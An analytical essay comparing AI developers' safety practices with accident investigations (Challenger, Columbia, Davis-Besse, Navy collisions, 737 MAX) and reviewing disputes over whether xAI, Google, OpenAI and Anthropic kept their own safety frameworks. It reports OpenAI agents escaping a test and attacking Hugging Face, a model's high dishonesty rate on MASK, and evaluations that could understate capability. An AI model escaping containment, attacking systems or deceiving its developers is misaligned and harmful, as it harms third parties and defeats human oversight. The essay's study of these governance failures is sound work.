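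Another difficulty is that AI developers get slower and less certain feedback than carrier crews. On a busy day a carrier crew makes up to a thousand arresting-gear settings and learns within seconds whether each was right. A mistake in one of a developer's few major evaluations may harm strangers months later, or never come to light. Sailors also agree on what a crash is, whereas people at an AI company may disagree about which of a model's possible harms are real. The crew repeats a known task, while much of a developer's work is research. The people who design and test new aircraft would be a closer comparison, but the Berkeley group did not study them. A developer's staff may come to ignore imported drills and checklists that don't fit research, much as pilots ignore a go-around rule they think is too strict.

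Deference to expertise is also harder when nobody is sure who the expert is. The person who best understands why a model performs well may know little about how a criminal would misuse it.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is too new for older safety research to apply. The carriers' history gives some support to their view. After 1946 the Navy had to relearn almost everything for jets and angled decks, with no manual on how to combine them and nowhere to practise but at sea. It did, but by the usual count the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 people in 1954 alone. The researchers who came aboard in the 1980s saw the result of decades of trial and error. An AI developer can learn by trial and error from small failures in a closed test environment, but nobody should want it to learn about severe harms that way.

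The best precedent Kroll and colleagues offer comes from the software industry. In *site reliability engineering*, a company decides beforehand how much failure it will accept. If a service should be available 99.9% of the time, its "error budget" is 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. When outages have used up the budget, product teams stop launching new features until the service is stable again. Leaders can often override this rule, but they have to accept a written review of the decision. Kroll and colleagues think the rule works largely because leaders commit to it before they know which launch it will delay.

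Technology companies use error budgets as a real gate under commercial pressure, which makes them better evidence than an analogy with ships. But outages cost the company money directly, and anyone can measure them to the minute. Catastrophic misuse would mainly hurt outsiders, and the chemical industry's voluntary code seems to have worked least well against that kind of harm. Nobody knows how to measure how much of a misuse budget a new model would use up.

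Kroll and colleagues argue that managers can't install a safety culture as if it were a product. A company that appoints an official critic without access or influence gets only the appearance of scrutiny, and a junior employee's objection will hold only if the organisation has already decided to accept the short-term loss. They offer little direct evidence that the practices they favour reduce harm from AI, and they acknowledge that the value of one of these practices, documentation, still needs testing.

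Some of what the Berkeley researchers saw should transfer anyway, because it doesn't depend on understanding the hazard. A developer could let any engineer halt a test run in which an agent does something unexpected, and promise not to punish mistaken halts. A false alarm would usually waste some hours of computing. Reports of odd events are useful even when nobody can explain them yet. A company can also build in slack without understanding the hazard. It can hire spare testers, train people to cover for one another, and protect the evaluation period from cuts, which the Navy failed to do. All of this costs money, which a company behind its rivals will find hardest to spend.

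This reasoning is weaker for release decisions, because a mistaken halt can cost weeks of sales. At OpenAI, where leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendation, deferring to expertise would mean that leaders name in advance the findings they will not overrule. They would be more willing to do so if a law or agreement bound competitors in the same way. An outsider could learn a lot about a company, whatever its written procedures, by asking how many times its staff stopped something last year and what happened to those who turned out to be wrong.

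## What accident investigations found

Accident investigators can usually obtain internal memos and question managers, so they can often reconstruct how people handled a written rule, sometimes hour by hour. Researchers who visit a ship or a hospital for a few weeks rarely get that much detail. Official inquiries into the loss of two space shuttles, a corroded nuclear reactor, two naval collisions and two airliner crashes all describe organisations whose written rules should have stopped or slowed the work.

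### Challenger

The space shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against burning gas. Each joint had a primary ring and a backup. In December 1982, NASA stopped classifying the backup as dependable, which meant that the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. But managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, kept citing the backup as a reason to accept damage to the primary ring.

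A safety check in which technicians forced air into a joint to test it for leaks made the damage more common. The air could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. In the first nine flights, when test pressures were lower, only one joint between segments showed damage. After NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of the flights had such damage. Engineers knew about this side effect, but the higher pressure was used because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that did not seal.

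A 1980 NASA letter contained the rule that should have stopped the flights. It made any unsolved problem this serious a *launch constraint* until engineers had fixed it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. In April 1985, gas burned past the primary ring in another joint, at a booster's nozzle, and damaged the backup ring. The primary ring lost 0.171 inches of rubber, more than the maximum of 0.090 inches that engineers had calculated.

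The Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a launch constraint in July. Lawrence Mulloy, its booster manager, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to the level above. Mulloy told the commission that a constraint required him to check before each flight whether the latest damage was within past experience. On this reading, if a damaged ring held on one flight, similar damage was acceptable on later flights.

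In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, asked for the O-ring problem to be closed while his team was still looking for a fix. When the commission's chairman asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy called this entry a mistake and said it was why no one mentioned the constraint at Challenger's readiness review. But the top-level review was held eight days earlier, when the system showed only that Thiokol had asked for closure.

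NASA's flight schedule was already more than it could manage. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, flew nine in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986. The Presidential Commission found that many contract employees at the launch site had worked 72 hours a week or more, and that fatigue had contributed to a serious incident minutes before a planned launch in January 1986.

On 27 January, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that the shuttle should not launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which it had flown. On that earlier flight, hot gas had got past two primary rings between segments and left black soot. Mulloy objected that they were proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing ones. His objection had some merit, because the launch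 criteria contained no temperature limit for the joints, and gas had also got past rings at 75°F (24°C). George Hardy, another Marshall manager, was appalled by the recommendation but said he would not launch against it.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made Thiokol's final decision to recommend launch. Later that night, Mulloy spoke to the shuttle programme's manager about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters. He did not mention the argument about the seals because he considered it settled at his own level.

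One temperature limit was written down. Thiokol's Allan McDonald understood that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F (4°C). Mulloy answered that this figure applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was still 55°F. McDonald called that reading asinine because so much propellant would stay warm for hours in almost any cold.

The managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, and saw no pattern. When the Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

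(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 1 in 300.

Nobody needed an accident to think of this comparison, because Thiokol's engineers already suspected the cold.

After the accident, NASA redesigned the joint, created a safety office at its headquarters and did not fly again until September 1988. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reproduces the commission's recommendation that the agency also match its flight rate to its resources and limit late changes of cargo.

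### Columbia

NASA's design requirements did not allow the shuttle's fuel tank to shed debris that could hit the spacecraft, but insulating foam came off on most flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that managers came to treat this as a maintenance problem to deal with between flights. After Atlantis lost foam in October 2002, managers let the next shuttles fly before engineers had explained the loss. They were also working to complete a stage of the International Space Station by a fixed date, 19 February 2004, and some had a screensaver that counted down to it.

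The day after Columbia's launch in January 2003, engineers studying film saw that a large piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck the orbiter, according to Spaceflight Now. They asked for better pictures, possibly from military satellites. Managers cancelled the requests, partly because nobody had established a formal requirement for the pictures. The engineers had to rely instead on a computer model that the accident investigation board later judged inadequate. The foam had broken the front edge of the left wing, and Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

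No booster seal destroyed another shuttle after Challenger in 1986, so NASA had corrected that fault. In Argyris's terms this was single-loop learning, because NASA fixed the fault without changing the practice behind it. Managers still treated a recurring violation as normal once enough flights had survived it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed the losses of Challenger and Columbia partly to "the failure of NASA's organizational system".

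Whether NASA learned from its first shuttle accident is hard to judge from the number of accidents. NASA lost one of its first 25 shuttle flights and one of the next 88, a difference that could easily be chance. The similar decisions before both accidents are better evidence that old habits continued, although NASA may have improved in ways that accident investigators had no reason to examine.

The board did not expect renewed vigilance to last. Warwick reported that the board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to complete before the next flight. In 2005, reviews found that the redesigned tank still did not meet the new limits on debris. According to *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*, managers changed the ground rules of the analysis. One manager told independent reviewers, "That's why we're changing the models, so we don't have to change the tank."

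Some reviewers, whose comments SpaceRef published, thought NASA's leaders had concentrated on the 15 required items and missed the organisational problems behind them. They wrote before the launch, so its outcome could not have influenced them. The shuttle then shed another large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flights for almost a year. But crews were by then inspecting the heat shield in orbit, and the shuttle flew 21 more times without a loss before it retired in 2011.

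### Davis-Besse

In early 2001, inspectors found dangerous cracks in metal tubes passing through the lid of a reactor vessel in South Carolina. That August, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or justify waiting longer. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March because an extra shutdown would be expensive. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant, but they accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002.

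Worse, the inspection found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water. Nobody was hurt, so this was a near miss.

The seven-week delay probably added little to the hole in the reactor lid, which had been growing for years. Davis-Besse's procedure required staff to remove acid deposits from the lid and examine the metal underneath, but staff had left some deposits in place, most recently in 2000. FirstEnergy also gave the NRC false information about how thorough its earlier inspections had been. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million in a settlement that deferred prosecution.

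The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the wish to spare FirstEnergy expense had influenced the NRC's decision, and that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman disputed this. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the NRC ordered regular lid inspections at similar reactors.

### The Navy collisions

In June 2017 the US destroyer Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and in August the destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore. The collisions killed seventeen sailors. Both ships belonged to the US Navy, whose flight decks the Berkeley researchers had admired.

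Navy crews were supposed to hold current certifications in skills such as seamanship and air warfare. But ships based in Japan were in constant demand, and their schedules had no dedicated training periods. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported this in 2015, when 7% of the warfare certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews in Japan had expired. By June 2017, 37% had expired, more than two-thirds of them at least five months earlier. Ships could still sail if officers wrote a risk plan describing how they would manage without the missing training and a superior approved it.

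The GAO did not compare the collision rates of certified and uncertified crews, so its percentages don't prove that expired certifications caused the collisions. The Navy's investigators found more immediate failures. The officer in charge of the Fitzgerald's watch did not call the captain as standing orders required, and sailors on the McCain misunderstood their controls and thought they had lost steering. A current certification would have helped only if the training behind it had covered such mistakes.

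The Navy cancelled the waivers and set up a separate command to judge whether ships in Japan were ready. But the GAO later found that the shortage of enlisted sailors on surface ships had grown from 8% of the number needed in 2016 to about 15% in 2020.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

When Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Regulators could then certify the result, the 737 MAX, as a variant, and airlines could avoid costly simulator training for pilots. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing gradually gave MCAS more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, and that each change was assessed as acceptable.

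Certification rules prohibited designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS fault within about four seconds, so it did not classify the fault as catastrophic. But one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns.

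A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after a faulty sensor triggered its MCAS flight-control software. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had sent pilots instructions, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, bringing the total deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after regulators in many other countries had done so. The 737 MAX returned to service in late 2020 with software that compares two sensors. Congress also gave the FAA more control over company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf.

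### What happened to the rules

| Case | Broken | Waived | Reinterpreted | Followed without effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Marshall did not report the launch constraint to the level above | The constraint, for six flights in a row | The 40°F limit, as applying only to the propellant | Readiness reviews took place on schedule but did not mention the seals |
| Columbia | The tank shed debris despite the design requirement | – | Foam loss, as a maintenance matter | Engineers assessed the damage, but without pictures |
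| Davis-Besse | Staff left acid on the lid, and FirstEnergy gave the NRC false information | The inspection date, by agreement with the NRC | – | – |
| Navy collisions | The Fitzgerald's watch officer did not call the captain | Expired certifications | – | Officers wrote risk plans that did not replace the missing training |
| 737 MAX | Boeing pilots hid from the FAA how widely MCAS could operate | – | A possible catastrophe, as a lesser fault that pilots could handle | Boeing staff completed the certification process |

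Most cases involved more than one kind of departure from procedure, and each kind needs a different remedy. Requiring senior managers to read a register of waivers might have helped at NASA, but it would not have revealed the acid under deposits that staff at Davis-Besse never removed.

### Who had to prove what

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He realised only several days later that the burden of proof had moved.

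The burden of proof determines what happens when neither side can prove its case. Suppose the limit for a shuttle launch is a 1% chance of disaster, and the evidence shows only that the risk is between 0.1% and 20%. The launch is delayed if the launch team must show that the risk is below the limit, but goes ahead if the engineers must show that it is above.

Thiokol's engineers faced an even harder test, because they felt they had to prove that the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five joints had not failed, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. The engineers could say, as Russell recalled in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, that "we're increasing the risk significantly".

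The Columbia board found the same reversal among the engineers who wanted pictures of the wing, and the NRC's inspector general described something similar at the agency. After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA initially said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft.

This evidence has weaknesses. Lund testified after the accident and had changed his own recommendation, so he had a reason to stress the pressure he was under. Mason said that NASA's remarks made little difference to him, and Hardy thought the discussion was much like earlier ones. But Lund's account is more credible because Boisjoly, who opposed the launch to the end, described the reversal in almost the same way.

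Applied literally, a rule that those who want to proceed must prove it is safe would stop every shuttle flight, because nobody can prove that a flight is safe. It is more practical to set a limit beforehand, as climbers do with a turnaround time. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about that limit.

### Applying the pattern to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues examined the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX accidents and identified four mechanisms. One is production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution. Another is past success, which leads people to mistake the absence of disaster for evidence of safety.

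The third mechanism is *structural secrecy*, in which ordinary division of labour and reporting lines keep information from those who need it. At NASA, an eighteen-page analysis in February 1985 included a warning that cold made leaks more likely. By the time it reached the top-level review, it was a one-page chart with no mention of temperature. The fourth is a weakening of outside oversight, as regulators get used to working with companies and come to trust them instead of checking them.

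Barkett and colleagues find all four at AI developers. Companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible trouble, people gain confidence in the model and the tests. Safety researchers, product teams and leaders work in separate groups with different incentives. Developers write their own frameworks, run the tests and enforce the results, which the paper compares to Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft.

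The comparison with Boeing has the best support, since the published frameworks show that developers choose their own thresholds, whereas Boeing needed approval from a regulator. The claim that the burden of proof has shifted at AI developers is much weaker. The paper cites four works for it, but three date from 2018 or earlier, before any of the frameworks existed, and one of those is a model of a hypothetical race. OpenAI's decision to restrict work on Astra before classifying it as Critical is evidence against the claim, at least in that case.

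Barkett and colleagues also argue that AI developers are in a worse position because mechanisms that appeared separately in earlier disasters now appear together. But they also describe all four mechanisms as common to the earlier cases. The Challenger disaster by itself involved schedule pressure, reassurance from 24 earlier flights, and senior officials who did not know about the waivers.

They conclude that organisations can comply fully with safety processes and still cause a catastrophe, so adding rules is unlikely to be enough. The five cases only partly support this. People completed procedures that failed to protect anyone, but people also broke rules that could have helped, so better enforcement might have been useful.

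The paper recommends that safety staff report outside the chain of managers who want a release and have the authority to stop it. Managers would have to answer objections in writing, outside evaluators would have independent funding, and each stage of a release would require new evidence of safety. NASA's experience suggests that the details of this independence matter. NASA created a separate safety office after Challenger, but the Columbia board found that its safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

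### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Barkett and colleagues chose their disasters because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms operate, not how often they end in failure. An AI developer that recognises all four in itself would need to know how often, and Bayes' theorem shows what is missing:

P(disaster | mechanisms) = P(mechanisms | disaster) × P(disaster) / P(mechanisms).

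Studies of disasters can estimate only how often the four mechanisms were present in organisations that had a disaster. Suppose they were present in all of them, and that 1 in 100 hazardous organisations has a disaster in a given decade. If 80 of the 100 have the mechanisms, each of those 80 has a 1.25% risk of disaster that decade. If only five have them, the risk for each is 20%. The same case studies would fit both situations, but the mechanisms would be a much more serious warning in the second.

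The failure that began the Three Mile Island accident had already happened elsewhere without serious harm. In September 1977, a relief valve of the same kind stuck open at Davis-Besse, and operators cut back the emergency water. The reactor was at low power, and they found the leak after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but the company still had not sent them when the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its failure to send them would have been just as bad if the crew there had found their leak as quickly, but few people would have studied it.

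When the space shuttle Columbia was lost, NASA's list of items whose failure could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew had 4,222 entries. Of these, 3,233 (77%) had waivers because NASA could not redesign or replace them. Very few of the waived items ever contributed to an accident. A waiver therefore did little to predict which item would fail next, although investigators working back from an accident could often find one.

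The paper also cites a review of 33 studies in five industries, which found normalisation of deviance in all five. This makes it more plausible that the mechanisms are widespread. But if they are equally widespread among organisations that never have a disaster, they can't help predict which organisation will have one.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge the warnings. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told rated the reported outcome as more likely than the others did, and were mostly unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Boisjoly's memo of July 1985, which warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order", is now hard to read as one worry among many. A fair test of NASA's judgement would include the equally alarming memos about parts that never failed.

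Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that full evidence exists only after the failure it would predict, so they can't offer a "smoking gun" for AI. Researchers' resignations and revised safety policies are consistent with normalisation, but also with companies learning under difficult conditions. It is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning at all, whereas engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring. AI developers also discuss these dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues think awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. They also acknowledge that they treat companies and governments too much alike.

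One proposed way to tell learning from normalisation is to study successive versions of developers' safety policies. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety findings and make thresholds stricter or clearer. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitors' moves and make the rules more permissive. This test would be useful because researchers could record their predictions before the next accident. But it would be hard to apply in 2026, when incidents and rival launches came so close together that one revision could follow both. A company might also tighten its policy while its practice loosened, which a study of policy documents would miss.

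A stronger study would include releases that went well. Several developers could record every waiver and overruled objection when it happens, before anyone knows the outcome. Researchers could then check whether waivers and overruled objections were more common before releases that caused harm than before releases that did not.

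## Outside checks of AI developers against their own policies

Outsiders rarely see the waivers and overruled objections inside an AI developer, but they can read its safety framework, its replies to journalists and the *system card*, a safety report published with a major model. Watchdog groups compare these documents, and most of the alleged breaches became known through such comparisons.

The cases fall into four kinds. Sometimes a company admits that it missed a requirement, but more often it denies that the requirement applied. In other cases, the company changes the requirement before it can apply, or gives something up to meet it.

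### A lapse that only the company could find

In October 2024 Anthropic reported on its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had published in September 2023. An internal review had found a few instances in which the company "fell short of meeting the full letter of its requirements". Staff finished one set of scheduled evaluations three days late, and the policy was unclear about where they should record changes to the tests. In some evaluations they left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step before it answers.

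Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case, partly because its models were still well short of the thresholds. That may be right, but the missing techniques are more worrying than the three days, because leaving them out makes a pass more likely, much as rushing does.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered these lapses, since the dates and test settings were internal. Admitting them shows some candour, but we still can't tell how many lapses the review missed, or whether Anthropic would be as open about one that put a release in doubt.

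### Breaches that the companies dispute

The clearest case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. Under the framework, xAI would deploy a model only if it had "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when given a reason to lie. One week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind several of the other complaints. The Information reported that a different watchdog, AI Lab Watch, spotted the mismatch in xAI's own documents.

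xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It could easily have written that exception into the framework a week earlier. Gallagher also argues that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. Since xAI had published both the limit and the score, anyone could compare them, and researchers with access to the model could repeat the test.

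A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had a rate of 49%, just under the limit. If xAI used the benchmark's 1,000 public questions, the margin of error from sampling alone is about 3 percentage points either way, so the result is weak evidence that the model's true rate is below half. The framework has no safety margin to account for sampling error.

In Google's case, the dispute is over which model the company released. Its framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had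 done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. The timing is consistent with that, but only Google can confirm which model Deep Think was using that week. Google did not publish the further tests in its reply.

### OpenAI's three disputes

The Midas Project's first complaint against OpenAI, in February 2026, was about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as its first with High capability in cybersecurity and wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Under the Preparedness Framework, those include protections against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developer, hides its abilities or otherwise works against what the developer intended. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these protections in place.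 OpenAI concedes on page 29 of the system card that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the extra protections only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Critics, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, said the text was not ambiguous. Outsiders could check that OpenAI had published its clarification in the model's system card rather than in an earlier revision of the framework, but they could not check whether the model lacked autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

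OpenAI handled two uncertain questions differently here. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but applied that level as a precaution. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but took the substitute tests as sufficient reason to leave the protections out. The burden of proof therefore fell on those who wanted to proceed in the first case, and on those who wanted more safeguards in the second, which was the one with additional work attached. This doesn't prove bad faith, since the substitute tests may have been good, but an independent reviewer should see this sort of choice before release.

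The dispute returned after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The Preparedness Framework says that if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached that level. The agents had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown security flaws. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had reached the Critical level under a plain reading of the framework.

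Johnston also pointed out a weakness in his own case. One route to the Critical level requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the agents had found the most severe kind. The other route requires a model to carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. Someone would have to judge how well defended Hugging Face was and how far the agents' assigned test had steered them towards an attack.

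OpenAI did not answer the question, but called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. It classified Astra as Critical in September, but that doesn't establish what the models could do in July either. Outsiders knew about the attack because the victim had detected it, but they lacked the test results that the classification depends on. Johnston added that a model able to work alone for days surely had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could not use its February defence to excuse missing protections now.

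The third complaint, in September, was about missing risk tiers. OpenAI's governance framework, published in May, commits the company to assess each new model in four categories (cyber offence, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each. According to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test two months earlier, but the system cards used the older Preparedness Framework, which according to the Midas Project has no assessment for loss of control.

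OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation. Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the system cards, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned them internally without publishing them or never assigned them at all. Withholding assigned tiers would be a failure of transparency if the framework or the law requires publication, while never assigning them would mean that OpenAI had skipped part of its own risk assessment.

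The May document might also have changed the legal status of the older Preparedness Framework. In February the Midas Project treated the framework as binding under California's law, but by July Nolan was describing it as a voluntary commitment. If both were right, the promise to halt development at the Critical level lost legal force two months before anyone accused OpenAI of breaking it.

### Changing the rule first

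Anthropic's policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which become stricter as models become more dangerous. In 2023 the company committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The promise was useful because it would have set the next rules before Anthropic had a model that needed them, and so before anyone had a launch date to protect.

In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped a promise from the 2023 version to define ASL-4 in detail. It still had not published that detail when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated". The company later added that its current policy defined the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4. This was true, but the original promise had also covered the tests that would give early warning of those capabilities. Anthropic had published a marked-up comparison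 of the two versions, but its main page on the policy's history did not mention the change, so readers had to open the comparison to find it.

Eight days before that release, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that run the model. There may have been good technical reasons, since few organisations can stop a skilled employee who already has access. But when the standard first applied to a model, Anthropic had to meet an easier version than it would have two weeks earlier. An auditor who checked compliance only on that day would have missed the change.

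In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped its central promise to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now relies more on published risk reports and plans for safety work.

The old pledge was never quite unconditional, though people often describe it that way. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the October 2024 version went further. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", though it would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. Version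 3.0 made an exception of this kind central to the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the change in a post that Gallagher quotes, writing that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Suppose the company has to stop for months if a model scores above 60 points on some test. Everyone who picks the questions or marks a doubtful answer knows that a point or two could decide whether it stops. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Outsiders cannot check that, but his account of the pressure itself is more credible because he had little to gain by admitting to it.

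Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave another reason. He told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's and Kaplan's reasons call for different remedies. If employees feel pressed to conclude that a model lacks a capability, the company could let someone with no stake in the launch make the finding, much as the Gujarat regulator took the choice of auditor away from factories. Removing the pause also relieves the pressure, but it makes an honest finding less useful because less depends on it. An outside evaluator would not solve Kaplan's problem, because an honest finding would still oblige Anthropic to stop while its rivals carried on. Only a rule that also binds the rivals would change that.

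The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this outcome. In July 2024 they wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors who fund billion-dollar training runs won't accept safety promises that reduce their returns. Gallagher concludes that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, not because its requirements were wrong. Kaplan's view is similar, but Gallagher, unlike Kaplan, concludes from this that binding rules are needed.

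California's law was supposed to provide an outside check on AI developers, and Anthropic endorsed it. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the policy, so breaking them does not breach the compliance framework. OpenAI splits its commitments between two documents in a similar way. A lawyer would probably recommend this arrangement to any company, which suggests the fault lies at least partly in a law that lets companies choose which commitments bind them.

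Comparing versions of a policy can show that a rule became weaker, but it doesn't reliably show why. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found commitments that had weakened without clear justification. They noted that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company made a sensible revision or backed away from a commitment unless it publishes its reasons along with the changes.

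### If a rival drops its safeguards

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

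A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if criminals can already get help with a weapon from one company's unprotected model, a second company's refusal prevents little additional harm. Refusals also block legitimate users.

The argument has two weaknesses. The first is that measuring risk relative to competitors could lead developers to weaken their safeguards collectively, as Stelling and colleagues warn. Suppose three developers' safeguards stop 99%, 95% and 90% of attempts at misuse, and each may fall to one point above the weakest. The first two can drop to 91%. If the third then drops to 80%, the others may follow to 81%, so the least careful company sets the standard for all three without anyone breaking their policy. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should slow this process. The second weakness is that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

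The other weakness is that the reasoning applies much better to misuse than to loss of control. A criminal who can already use one model gains little from a second. But if agents escape from two companies' test environments, the first escape doesn't make the second any less harmful. A well-drafted clause would therefore specify that a rival's carelessness is no reason for a company to monitor its own agents less closely.

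### Safeguards that cost something

Developers have also kept to their policies when it was inconvenient. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, but it released the model with them because it could not rule this out. The protections included tighter security and classifiers, which are AI systems that detect and block requests about biological and other weapons.

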